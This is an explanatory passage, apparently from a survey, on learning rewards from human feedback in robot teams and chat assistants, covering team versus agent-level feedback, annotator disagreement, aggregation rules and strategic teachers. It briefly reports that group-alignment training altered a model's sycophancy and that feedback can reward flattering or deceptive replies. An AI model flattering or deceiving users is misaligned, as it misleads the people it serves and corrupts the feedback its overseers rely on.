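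Sharing a reward function doesn't help with every kind of data. If one robot works and the other idles in every recording, the team always scores g(work) + g(idle), and the comparisons reveal nothing about g. The ambiguity can also return if the function takes the teammates' behaviour into account. For any function f, the program could add to each agent's reward

$$f(x_i)-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}f(x_j)$$

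These additions sum to zero across the team, so they cannot be detected from team comparisons. With two robots, for example, the function could give an undeserved bonus to whichever robot works while the other idles, and take the same amount from the idle one.

Theoretical work also shows a need for recordings in which one agent changes its behaviour. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) study games in which every agent has its own reward and its own preferences between recordings. They look for a Nash equilibrium between the agents' policies, and prove that recordings of the equilibrium alone are not enough to learn it, because these recordings don't show what an agent would gain by deviating. Recordings that also cover every deviation by a single agent are enough. In their experiments, adding trivial recordings to expert ones improved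 performance significantly.

One guarantee in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) requires that the recordings show how the world responds to actions and that the differences between compared recordings vary enough to reveal the rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only the first condition, because its data already contain rewards.

The same total reward can also be spread differently over time. A four-step recording worth 4 points could earn 1 point at each step, or all 4 at the last step. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models tend to produce spikes like the second, which are hard to train with. They added a penalty for squared differences between the rewards at neighbouring steps. Here, those squared differences add up to 16 for the spike and 0 for the even spread. The penalty makes training easier, but it assumes that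 rewards change gradually and can't show when the team earned them.

### Training from team comparisons alone

In *O-MAPL*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) trained teams entirely from recordings and team comparisons. They point out that no preference data labelled by people existed for teams of agents, so they used two artificial judges. One was a rule that preferred the recording from the better set of players, and the other was GPT-4o, which read details of the game such as the units' remaining health and positions. Each judge labelled 2,000 pairs of recordings per task for battles in the video game StarCraft II.

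O-MAPL skips the reward model and learns directly how much future reward the team can expect. It estimates a value $q_i$ for each agent's action and adds these up with weights that depend on the situation:

$$Q_{\text{team}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,q_i(o_i,a_i)+b$$

Each agent then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those taken when the team's value was higher than expected. Every agent uses the same weight for a given moment, whoever was responsible for the success, so this last step resembles training on a shared reward.

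The table averages the win rates over all 19 battle scenarios.

| Method | Judged by the rule | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the preferred recordings | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Train each agent separately on the team's comparisons | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Fit a reward model, then train the team | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Add up the agents' values with equal weights | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL, with learned weights | 35.1% | 38.5% |

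Treating the team's verdict as a verdict on each agent separately did worse than plain imitation. Most of the improvement came from modelling the team's value as a sum, and learned weights added about three more points.

Every method did better with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule's. This may be because the rule ranks recordings only by where they came from. It always puts a weak team's lucky game below a strong team's bad one, whereas GPT-4o had information about how the units were doing.

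### Marking the lazy boats

A judge who can tell the agents apart can rate them individually. In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) simulated five uncrewed boats defending an island against five faster intruders. After each episode, the judge labeled each defending boat good or lazy. The program turned these labels into pairwise comparisons in which every good boat ranked above every lazy one. If two of the five boats were lazy, this gave 3 × 2 = 6 comparisons.

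The method is meant for human judges, but here the judge was a script ChatGPT wrote. It checked one of three rules: stay inside a circle, don't cross another boat's path dangerously, or take one intruder each. Kim and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each rule on 10,000 episodes, and each model applied the same scoring function to every boat. The table shows how often the models predicted the judge's preferences, and how well the boats followed each rule before and after training.

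| Rule | Accuracy, team-level feedback | Accuracy, agent-level feedback | Rule followed before | Rule followed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7% | 72.4% |
| Don't cross paths | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6% | 45.0% |
| One intruder each | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6% | 59.9% |

Agent-level feedback helped when the rule involved several boats at once. This is consistent with the ambiguity described above, since the reward function took the other boats' movements into account. Agent-level feedback also provided more comparisons per episode than a single judgment of the whole team would have, which may explain part of the gain.

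Kim and colleagues trained boats only with agent-level feedback because team-level feedback had produced poorer reward models. The last two columns therefore compare trained boats with untrained ones, and don't show the effect of judging each boat individually. The same script produced both the training labels and the final scores. The share of episodes in which the boats defended the island started at 85.3% and ended between 84.7% and 89.5%, depending on the rule. The share fell to zero when the feedback counted for too much in the total reward.

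Comparisons between teammates show which boat did better, but not whether the team did well. If all five boats are lazy, there is no good boat to compare them with, and the episode yields no feedback. More generally, adding 10 to the score of every boat in an episode would not change any comparison between those boats. Comparing whole teams shows which team did better, though not which boats were responsible. Kim and colleagues kept the original reward for defending the island, which covers the team's success.

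Even with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong, the reward models were right at least 91% of the time. But the wrong labels were random, and a person who consistently misunderstood one of the rules could do more damage.

### Advice in words

Written advice can tell an agent what to do, which marking it as lazy doesn't. In *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a person watched recordings of three simulated cooks in the game Overcooked and wrote advice, such as that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion. GPT-4o matched each piece of advice to a cook and turned it into a reward by filling in a template. For the onion advice, the red chef's reward was the negative of its distance from the onion. The person could step in at most five times during training.

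Advice can be wrong, so the program gave each new reward a weight. It raised the weight if the team's score in the original game rose after the advice, and lowered it otherwise. Older advice gradually counted for less.

The main test used a divided kitchen in which the cooks had to pass ingredients to each other for a three-vegetable salad.

| Use of the advice | Average return |
|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 43.1 |
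| Repeatedly, without sorting it by cook | 45.3 |
| Repeatedly, sorted by cook, fixed weights | 68.7 |
| Repeatedly, sorted by cook, adjusted weights | 102.7 |

Sorting the advice by cook and adjusting its weight both seem to matter, but the overall gain is uncertain. Wang and colleagues report two different returns for the full method on the same task, 102.7 in one comparison and 164.8 after 400 rounds of training in another, and don't explain the difference. Cooks without advice reached 27.4 after 1,000 rounds. Cooks with a simple handwritten bonus for picking up or chopping ingredients reached 94.9. If 102.7 is the right figure for the full method, the advice was only slightly better than that bonus.

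To test bad advice, Wang and colleagues falsely told the program that the cooks had succeeded and had nothing to improve. The cooks then did slightly worse than cooks without advice. This is a mild test, because false praise contains no instruction that could mislead them. The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, bad advice can lower performance only by a limited amount, no matter how many rounds are given.

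The proof depends on a game score to check the advice against, as with the Pac-Man teachers, whose reliability a program could estimate from the score. That check would penalize a teacher whose aim differs from what the score measures. If a warehouse scored its robots on punctual deliveries, the safety officer's advice to stop near people would lower the score, and the program would give that advice less weight.

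The three chefs had separate policies, so advice for the red chef changed only the red chef's policy. If they had shared one policy, the reward for approaching the onion would have changed how all three acted, and they might all have headed for it unless each agent's observations included which chef it was.

*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) gives agents with a shared policy different priorities without asking anyone to judge individual agents. A person sets weights for the team, for example 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for safety. A team that scores 10 on speed and 4 on safety then earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Each agent also has its own weights, which the program adjusts according to whether the resulting policy updates raise the team's weighted score. An agent that often works near people could emphasise safety while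 its teammates emphasise speed.

Xia and Herrmann's agents shared one network, and each received an identifying label. The method estimated each agent's contribution to each objective separately, using a counterfactual baseline like COMA's. Xia and Herrmann report better trade-offs between objectives than the methods they compared against, especially when an agent's weights could change with the situation. The rewards came from formulas, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with a human judge's inconsistent scores.

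### AI models as judges

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the human adviser with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which watched the cooks at one frame per second. Its advice read like a person's but was vague. It suggested better coordination, whereas the human adviser had pointed out that the cooks were using the wrong vegetable and serving it uncut. The program could not turn Gemini's remarks into useful rewards, and the cooks hardly improved. GPT-4o had an easier task in O-MAPL, where it read the game state as text and only had to choose the better of two recordings.

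Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and current models may give better advice. They may also be better than the models in early tests at finding the agent that caused a failure. The 2025 benchmark Who&When tests this ability on annotated records of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating language models. The judge has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time.

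Having a model read the record takes much less computation than running the task again without each agent, as difference rewards require. But a judge with that accuracy would blame the wrong agent almost half the time. In a team that shares one policy, each such mistake would discourage a harmless action in every agent. Random mistakes would mostly add noise, but a judge that tended to blame whichever agent spoke last would do lasting harm by training the shared policy to avoid whatever agents do at the end of a task.

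### Groups of people who demonstrate together

A recording of a group demonstrating a task shows what each person did, so a judgment of the whole group does not have to be divided among its members. For *EgoSwarm*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded about 50 hours of people working together, for example handing objects to each other or carrying them jointly. Each person wore a headset with six cameras, a motion sensor and a radio tag that measured the distance to the others. The robots later carried the same headset, so their observations had the same form as the people's recordings.

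A program reconstructed where the participants were, which objects they shared and when they were in contact. One network learned to coordinate from the whole group's records. A second network learned to reproduce the first network's decisions using only one robot's own observations and short messages from its neighbours. All the robots ran this second network, so what one participant did could help to train every robot.

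To learn how to turn human movements into robot movements, the system also needed recordings of people steering the robots. Liu and colleagues tested it mainly with three robots, giving each version 30 attempts at each task.

| System | Sorting laundry | Moving a box | Handling a wire harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% | 72.2% |
| Half of the human group recordings | 63.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
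| No human group recordings | 33.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 22.2% |
| Simpler messages between robots | 63.3% | 56.7% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| No messages | 43.3% | 46.7% | 36.7% | 42.2% |
| One controller with all the robots' observations | 80.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 58.9% |

The human recordings added 50 percentage points with the same amount of robot data. However, the system without them did much worse than the simpler policy that used no messages. The full design may need the human recordings to work properly, in which case the 50 points overstate what such recordings would add to a simpler system.

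People who carry a box together settle most of their disagreements before the program receives any data. If one person pulls left and the other pulls right, the recording shows where the box went in the end. This is convenient for training, but it means Liu and colleagues did not have to combine input from conflicting teachers. None of the other studies in this section had several people direct or judge the same swarm while disagreeing about what it should do.

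In such a case, team-level feedback could hide the disagreement completely. Suppose the shift manager and the safety officer both press "bad" after the minute in which robot 2 stopped and the other three drove on, the manager because robot 2 stopped and the officer because the others didn't. If they marked individual robots as lazy, as the judge of the boats did, the manager would supply three comparisons in which the other robots beat robot 2, and the officer would supply the same three reversed. The marks would make the conflict visible, but the best-fitting reward model would give all four robots the same score and so contain no information about whether to stop.

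## Teachers who want different things, in the training of language models

The marks from the manager and the officer cancelled out because a reward model gives each piece of behaviour a single score. Developers of chat assistants have the same problem with far more teachers, often hundreds or thousands. Researchers who collect labels for text had encountered this disagreement much earlier, and many had stopped treating it as error.

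### From one right label to many

In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty called it a myth that each item in a crowdsourced dataset has one correct label. Dawid and Skene's method relies on that assumption. People may reasonably disagree about whether a reply is sarcastic or a joke is offensive, and the split in their answers is then worth recording.

A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements asks research groups to predict how annotators' labels split. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) recounts its history. The 2021 edition used six datasets, including images, but only one subjective task, recognising humour. The 2023 edition moved to subjective topics such as hate speech and misogyny, and 30 groups submitted predictions. The 2025 edition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference, and drew 15 teams.

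In a 2025 shared task, four annotators rated whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, a weak yes, which none of them gave. Teams could predict either the share of annotators who chose each rating or each annotator's rating.

The second task needs a model that can give different outputs for different annotators. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) reports an early attempt that treated each annotator's labels as a separate prediction target. It did no better than a plain model with a single output, though the scoring that year measured only the overall level of disagreement. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the organisers' report on that edition, left open how useful it is to model individual annotators. In 2025 some teams gave the model the annotator's background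 along with the text, and others showed a language model examples of that annotator's earlier labels. Two of these teams calculated their predicted shares by adding up predictions for individual annotators.

Some disagreement between annotators is still error. For one of the 2025 datasets, four annotators labelled each item and explained their choice, then judged whether every explanation was valid. A label is probably a mistake if nobody finds its explanation valid afterwards, but when two different labels both have valid explanations, they reflect a difference of interpretation. The competition used only the first round of labels.

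### What pooling does to a divided group

If half of the annotators found a joke offensive, a classifier can output that fraction and leave the decision to someone else, but a chat assistant has to either tell the joke or withhold it.

Suppose 60% of teachers prefer answer A by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer answer B by 6. Let σ(x) be the Bradley–Terry probability that a teacher picks an answer with a lead of x. If the developer pools the comparisons without recording who made them, the probability that A wins is

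$$P(A\succ B)=0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-6)=0.6\times 0.881+0.4\times 0.002=0.53$$

The reward model therefore gives A a small lead of 0.12. But A's average utility minus B's is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so B is better on average.

The error arises because the formula levels off as a teacher's preference gets stronger. A teacher whose favourite leads by 2 picks it 88% of the time, and one whose favourite leads by 6 picks it 99.8% of the time. A teacher who cares three times as much therefore picks their favourite only about 12 percentage points more often in the data.

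With many comparisons from each identified teacher, a program could fit the two groups separately and recover the leads of 2 and 6. Even then, the formula treats a more consistent preference as a stronger one, so someone who always picks the answer with tidier formatting would seem to care intensely about formatting.

### Ranking answers by their average win rate

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the feedback. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly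 helps the majority but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

They prove that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. The main step is to set the derivative of the training error to zero. Apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite, this gives, for every answer a,

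$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(\hat r_a-\hat r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

The left side is the total of a's predicted win rates, and the right side is the total of its actual win rates. An answer with a higher score has higher predicted win rates, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the actual totals.

Adding a third answer can change which of the first two ranks higher. For example, suppose 60% of teachers rank the answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses according to their ranking.

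| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | −1.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Without C, A would have won, so a developer could reverse the result by adding a weak answer to the labelling job. B, the Borda winner, is still a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of teachers rank A last.

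Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling gives the same order as average utility if the differences between teachers work like random noise of the same kind for every answer. Opinions about the Pell Grant break this condition because they vary far more than opinions about most advice. They prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons by anonymous teachers, no matter how many comparisons it has.

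Their own proposal is to make the disagreement visible. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores with a mean μ and a spread s, and fits them with

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A cautious developer can then train the policy on a low point of each range. An answer with mean 6 and spread 3 has a first percentile of about −1, while one with mean 5 and spread 1 has a first percentile of 2.7 and would win.

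They tested this on comparisons from Anthropic, half judged by people for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to break a chatbot's safeguards. A version of the new method with the cautious rule did so on 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. In the warehouse, stopping and driving on would still have the same average score, but both would have a wide spread. The spread doesn't show why opinions vary, though, because a teacher's inconsistency widens it just as a conflict of values does.

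### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion. This is the best average utility any policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population on which the method does worst. A method with a distortion of 1 always reaches the best average utility, while one with a distortion of 3 may reach only a third of it.

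They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same precision β, and that the number of comparisons grows without limit. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 3.01 at β = 6. Noisy choices are better for this purpose because they reveal how strongly people feel. At high β everyone picks their favourite almost every time, whether they care a little or a lot.

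The proof of the bound uses a population in which every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the comparisons contain no information about which answer is best. A small minority gets utility 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The majority gets a tiny utility from every answer except that one. With β = 6 and a tiny utility of 0.01, the comparisons are evenly split when the minority is 2.9% of the population. The special answer then has an average utility of 0.029 and the others 0.0097, a ratio of 3.01.

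Ordinary pooled training can do worse than the bound. If the policy is free to choose any answer, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, and for large β it is at least about β. In practice, developers also penalise the policy for moving far from its starting model, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In the example behind this result, most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misorders the other two answers, which are the ones the policy has to choose between.

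Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by not using a reward model. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time on average against those of any other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the bound, however the developer chose the pairs and however close the policy must stay to its starting model.

This guarantee covers the worst case, but Nash learning can still choose the wrong answer. To put the 60/40 example on their scale, let β = 6, so that the majority gets ⅓ from A and 0 from B, and the minority gets 0 from A and 1 from B. A wins 53% of comparisons, so Nash learning and pooled training both choose it. A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.40, so the distortion is 2.

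### Five policies for the same two groups

The next table compares ways of serving these two groups.

| Policy | How often it gives B | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training or Nash learning | Never | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Maximise the worst-off group's utility | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Draw a teacher at random and give their favourite | 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
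| Maximise average utility | Always | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Give each group its own favourite | Only to the minority | 0.33 | 1 | 0.60 |

Maximising average utility looks best among the policies that treat everyone alike, but it gives the majority nothing. It also requires comparing one person's utility with another's, which cannot be done from their choices alone.

### Protecting the worst-off group

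Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, follow an egalitarian principle from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. The policy should maximise the reward of whichever group u does worst under it:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r_u(y)\bigr]$$

The program first finds the groups with EM, where the hidden quantity is now each teacher's group. It alternates between assigning each teacher to the reward model that best predicts their comparisons and refitting each model on the teachers assigned to it. The program then trains the policy in rounds, each time on the reward model of the group currently worst off.

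To show the problem, Chakraborty and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on feedback from two simulated groups of teachers, one larger than the other. The researchers used GPT-4 both to simulate all the teachers and to compare the trained policies' answers on 50 prompts with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B.

| Majority to minority | Reward model accuracy, majority | Reward model accuracy, minority | Policy's win rate, majority | Policy's win rate, minority |
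|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to make the reward model predict the minority's choices worse than chance. The MaxMin policy did well for both groups. Its two reward models were trained on groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the first row. Compared with that row, the minority gained 8 points. On two other pairs of groups, it gained 2 and 3 points, but with 50 prompts, gains that small amount to only one or two answers.

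The best argument for this approach is that a group's protection doesn't depend on its size. In the five-policy table, the max-min policy would give B 25% of the time even if the minority were 1% of the population. This is also the approach's main drawback, because a very small group can make the result worse for everyone else.

It can also protect the wrong people. In the table, the policy gives A three quarters of the time because the majority gets so little out of either answer that it needs many A's to reach the minority's level. Deciding who is worst off also requires a common zero point for the two groups' scores. Comparisons don't supply one, so the developer has to choose it, and that choice can determine which group gets the protection.

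A less drastic option is to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to maximising a weighted average in which people who would fall below their minimum get extra weight. In the example, guaranteeing each group at least 0.1 would let the policy give B 70% of the time, for an average of 0.34. Raising the minimum as far as possible gives the max-min policy.

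They applied such minimums to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Without a minimum, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. A minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences.

### Choosing a voting rule by its properties

A developer who doesn't trust comparisons of utility can choose a voting rule by the properties, or axioms, it satisfies. One axiom requires the rule to choose an answer if everyone prefers it. Another requires the rule to choose an answer if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Borda count violates the second axiom, as the three-answer example shows, while Nash learning satisfies it when the policy is free to choose any answer. The main advantage of choosing by axioms is that a developer can announce and defend the rule before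 anyone knows whom it will favour.

A reasonable axiom can rule out the answer with the highest average utility. Many people would accept that an answer which loses to every other answer by majority vote should not win. But a slight change to the population that Gölz and colleagues used for their proof makes one answer lose narrowly to all the others, although its average utility is three times as high, so any rule that follows the axiom must reject it. The distortion bound therefore still applies to such rules when each person supplies several comparisons, even though the program could then learn more about how each person's choices are related.

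### Drawing a teacher at random

A random dictatorship draws one teacher for each question and does what that teacher would want. It gives minorities influence in proportion to their numbers, it satisfies the first axiom, and no teacher can gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if people's utilities are weighted sums of known features of the answers, a developer can use a single model that answers partly at random instead of a separate model for each teacher. Each person gets the same average result as with separate models, either exactly or as closely as desired.

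They also show that pooled training already resembles such a lottery if the model picks between answers with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always picking the one with the higher score. When the questions in training and in use have the same distribution, everyone's average welfare is the same as if the model drew a labeller for each question and copied their choice. Each person's chance of being drawn is their share of the labels.

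A teacher's influence in such a system therefore depends on how many of the labels they supply. If the 60% who prefer A supplied 90% of the labels and always chose their favourite, the model would give A 90% of the time. The most active viewer of *Twitch Plays Robotics*, who gave about an eighth of all votes, would have as much influence as an eighth of the population. A random dictatorship with equal weights would cut that viewer's weight to 1/827. MaxMin training would optimise for whichever group was doing worst, regardless of how many votes it had cast.

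Drawing teachers at random can greatly reduce average welfare when a few people have strong preferences and many have weak, opposing ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit, but they found only a limited loss in data on kidney allocation, food donations, dilemmas for driverless cars and chatbot answers.

Randomness is also a poor way to settle safety questions. If 60% of teachers want a chatbot to refuse a request and it refuses 60% of the time, a user who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting an answer.

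### Letting the policy know who is asking

Teachers' preferences conflict only if the policy must treat everyone alike. A chat assistant often has information about its user from settings or earlier conversations. One set of parameters can serve several groups if the policy takes the user's group as an input, just as a robot's index lets a shared policy give robots different roles.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does this for groups that overlap. Someone may be both a parent and a coffee expert, but can get only one answer. Learning separately for every combination of six groups could split the data into up to 64 small datasets. The algorithm instead keeps one lottery over the possible answers for each group, and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. After a comparison, it updates the lotteries of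 all the user's groups. A group gains weight if its lottery would have done better than the mixture.

They prove that the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues holds for every group, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The bound falls towards 1 when the members of a group share a favourite answer. Small groups need more data, because the error depends on the number of comparisons from the group. To reach the same accuracy for a group that makes up 5% of users, the total number of comparisons collected from all users must be 20 times what the whole population would need.

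The main experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The program received one simulated comparison per person, but not the ratings. For the second column, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in the role of 16 different characters. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group, so lower is better.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
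| Policy that knows the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee task, an untrained policy served the worst-off group better than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Those methods raised average welfare by moving towards the majority's taste, which left several groups worse off. Random choice did badly on the second task because two of the six answers were factually wrong. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups partly by looking at the data and included some with unusual tastes, so the gain might be smaller for groups chosen without that knowledge.

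Personalisation has side effects too. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports that training a model to match a demographic group's opinions also changed how sycophantic it was on unrelated inputs. The size and direction of the change depended on the group, so measuring only how well the opinions match would miss this change. Group membership is also only a rough guide to what an individual wants.

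A deeper limit is that many decisions affect several people at once. Two people can each drink the coffee they prefer, but a kidney can go to only one patient. A robot at a crossing cannot both stop for the safety officer and drive on for the manager. Knowing who the teachers are makes it possible to weigh their interests, but it doesn't determine how much weight each teacher should get.

### When several answers are acceptable

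A comparison requires a teacher to choose one answer even if both are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge answers one at a time. Each of 107 prompts had three answers, and three people marked each answer acceptable or not. If a prompt asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, a person might accept 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

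On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three people. Training on a single winner would discard all but one of these acceptable answers. This matters when a group is divided. If 60% prefer A but would also accept B, and the other 40% would accept only B, then everyone would accept B, but comparisons alone would not show that.

The data support a weaker conclusion than the one Chua and colleagues draw about coexisting cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The high share of such prompts in the data therefore shows that people were often willing to accept more than one answer, but not that different communities favoured different ones. The participants' written reasons, some of which refer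 to local customs or history, are better evidence of differences between communities.

The study also reports that picking one winner exaggerates the first answer's lead. Answer A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although the three had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts. Ties are common with only three judges, and how the program broke them may explain much of this gap. If the program gave ties to the earlier letter, three equally acceptable answers would win about 56, 31 and 19 times.

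A model that gives written answers can sometimes avoid choosing between conflicting views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims for a model whose users disagree. A model that follows Overton pluralism sets out the range of reasonable views in one answer, so a chatbot could explain both 1957 and 1963. A steerable model adopts the views of a chosen group, as in the coffee experiment. A distributional model gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who hold it, as a random dictatorship does. Setting out both views doesn't help when the policy has to act, or when the disagreement is about whether to answer at all.

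### What the teachers are there to do

The right rule also depends on why the developer asked the teachers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct.

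| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' own labels | Treat it as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement with one another | Usually follow the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement | Keep the proportions |
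| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | Use a rule that can be defended as fair |

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a clear case of extension. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they usually rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne's example of authority is "jury learning", which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their system models each annotator separately, and the developer chooses which people or groups decide and in what proportions.

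The methods for estimating teachers' error rates suit only the first two rows, where a teacher's answer can be right or wrong. Coyne warns against mixing the roles carelessly. A company that removes annotators for disagreeing with its designers and then presents the result as the public's view appears to have handed over responsibility, but it still holds that responsibility.

One can reasonably ask whether annotators can have any authority over the company that hires and instructs them. Coyne replies that organisations sometimes create bodies whose decisions bind them, as governments do with independent agencies, and that a company would have to consent to being bound. But the company would still choose the rule for combining the votes, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this rule determines how much each person counts.

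Coyne's main recommendation is to split the feedback by subject and give each subject its own procedure. Designers could decide a chatbot's tone, experts could judge its advice on medicine doses, and a representative panel could decide how it handles political controversy. How to weigh the subjects against each other remains open, and Coyne suggests asking again who should decide that. In the warehouse, the safety officer might have the final say on stopping near people and the manager on the order of deliveries, so whether a robot stops at a crossing would no longer depend on how many times each of them pressed "bad".

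## Dishonest teachers and easily manipulated teachers, from 2024 on

Dividing decisions between the safety officer and the manager settles whose judgment counts on each subject, but it still relies on both to report it honestly. A teacher who knows how the program combines feedback may get a result they prefer by exaggerating. Even sincere feedback can do harm if a teacher approves of a reply because it flatters or deceives them. When every agent runs the same policy, feedback from a few such teachers can change the replies everyone else gets.

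### When exaggeration pays

Suppose three teachers choose one number for a shared policy, such as how cautious a robot should be on a scale with no fixed ends. Their ideal settings are 2, 3 and 7. If all three report honestly and the program takes the mean, the setting is 4. The third teacher can get 7 by reporting 16, because (2 + 3 + 16)/3 = 7. The first teacher could respond by reporting −13, which brings the mean down to 2. The reports are then a poor guide to what the teachers want.

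If the program takes the median, the setting is 3, and it stays at 3 when the third teacher reports 16. Any report above 3 has the same effect as an honest 7, and a report below 3 would only lower the setting. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof when each teacher has one ideal setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it.

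Teachers who compare two options can't type in an inflated score such as 16, but they can still exaggerate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a teacher who values one option 1 unit more than the other picks it 73% of the time. If they deliberately pick it 95% of the time, the fitted difference is 2.9 units, and the program treats their preference as about three times as strong as it is.

### What strategyproof training costs

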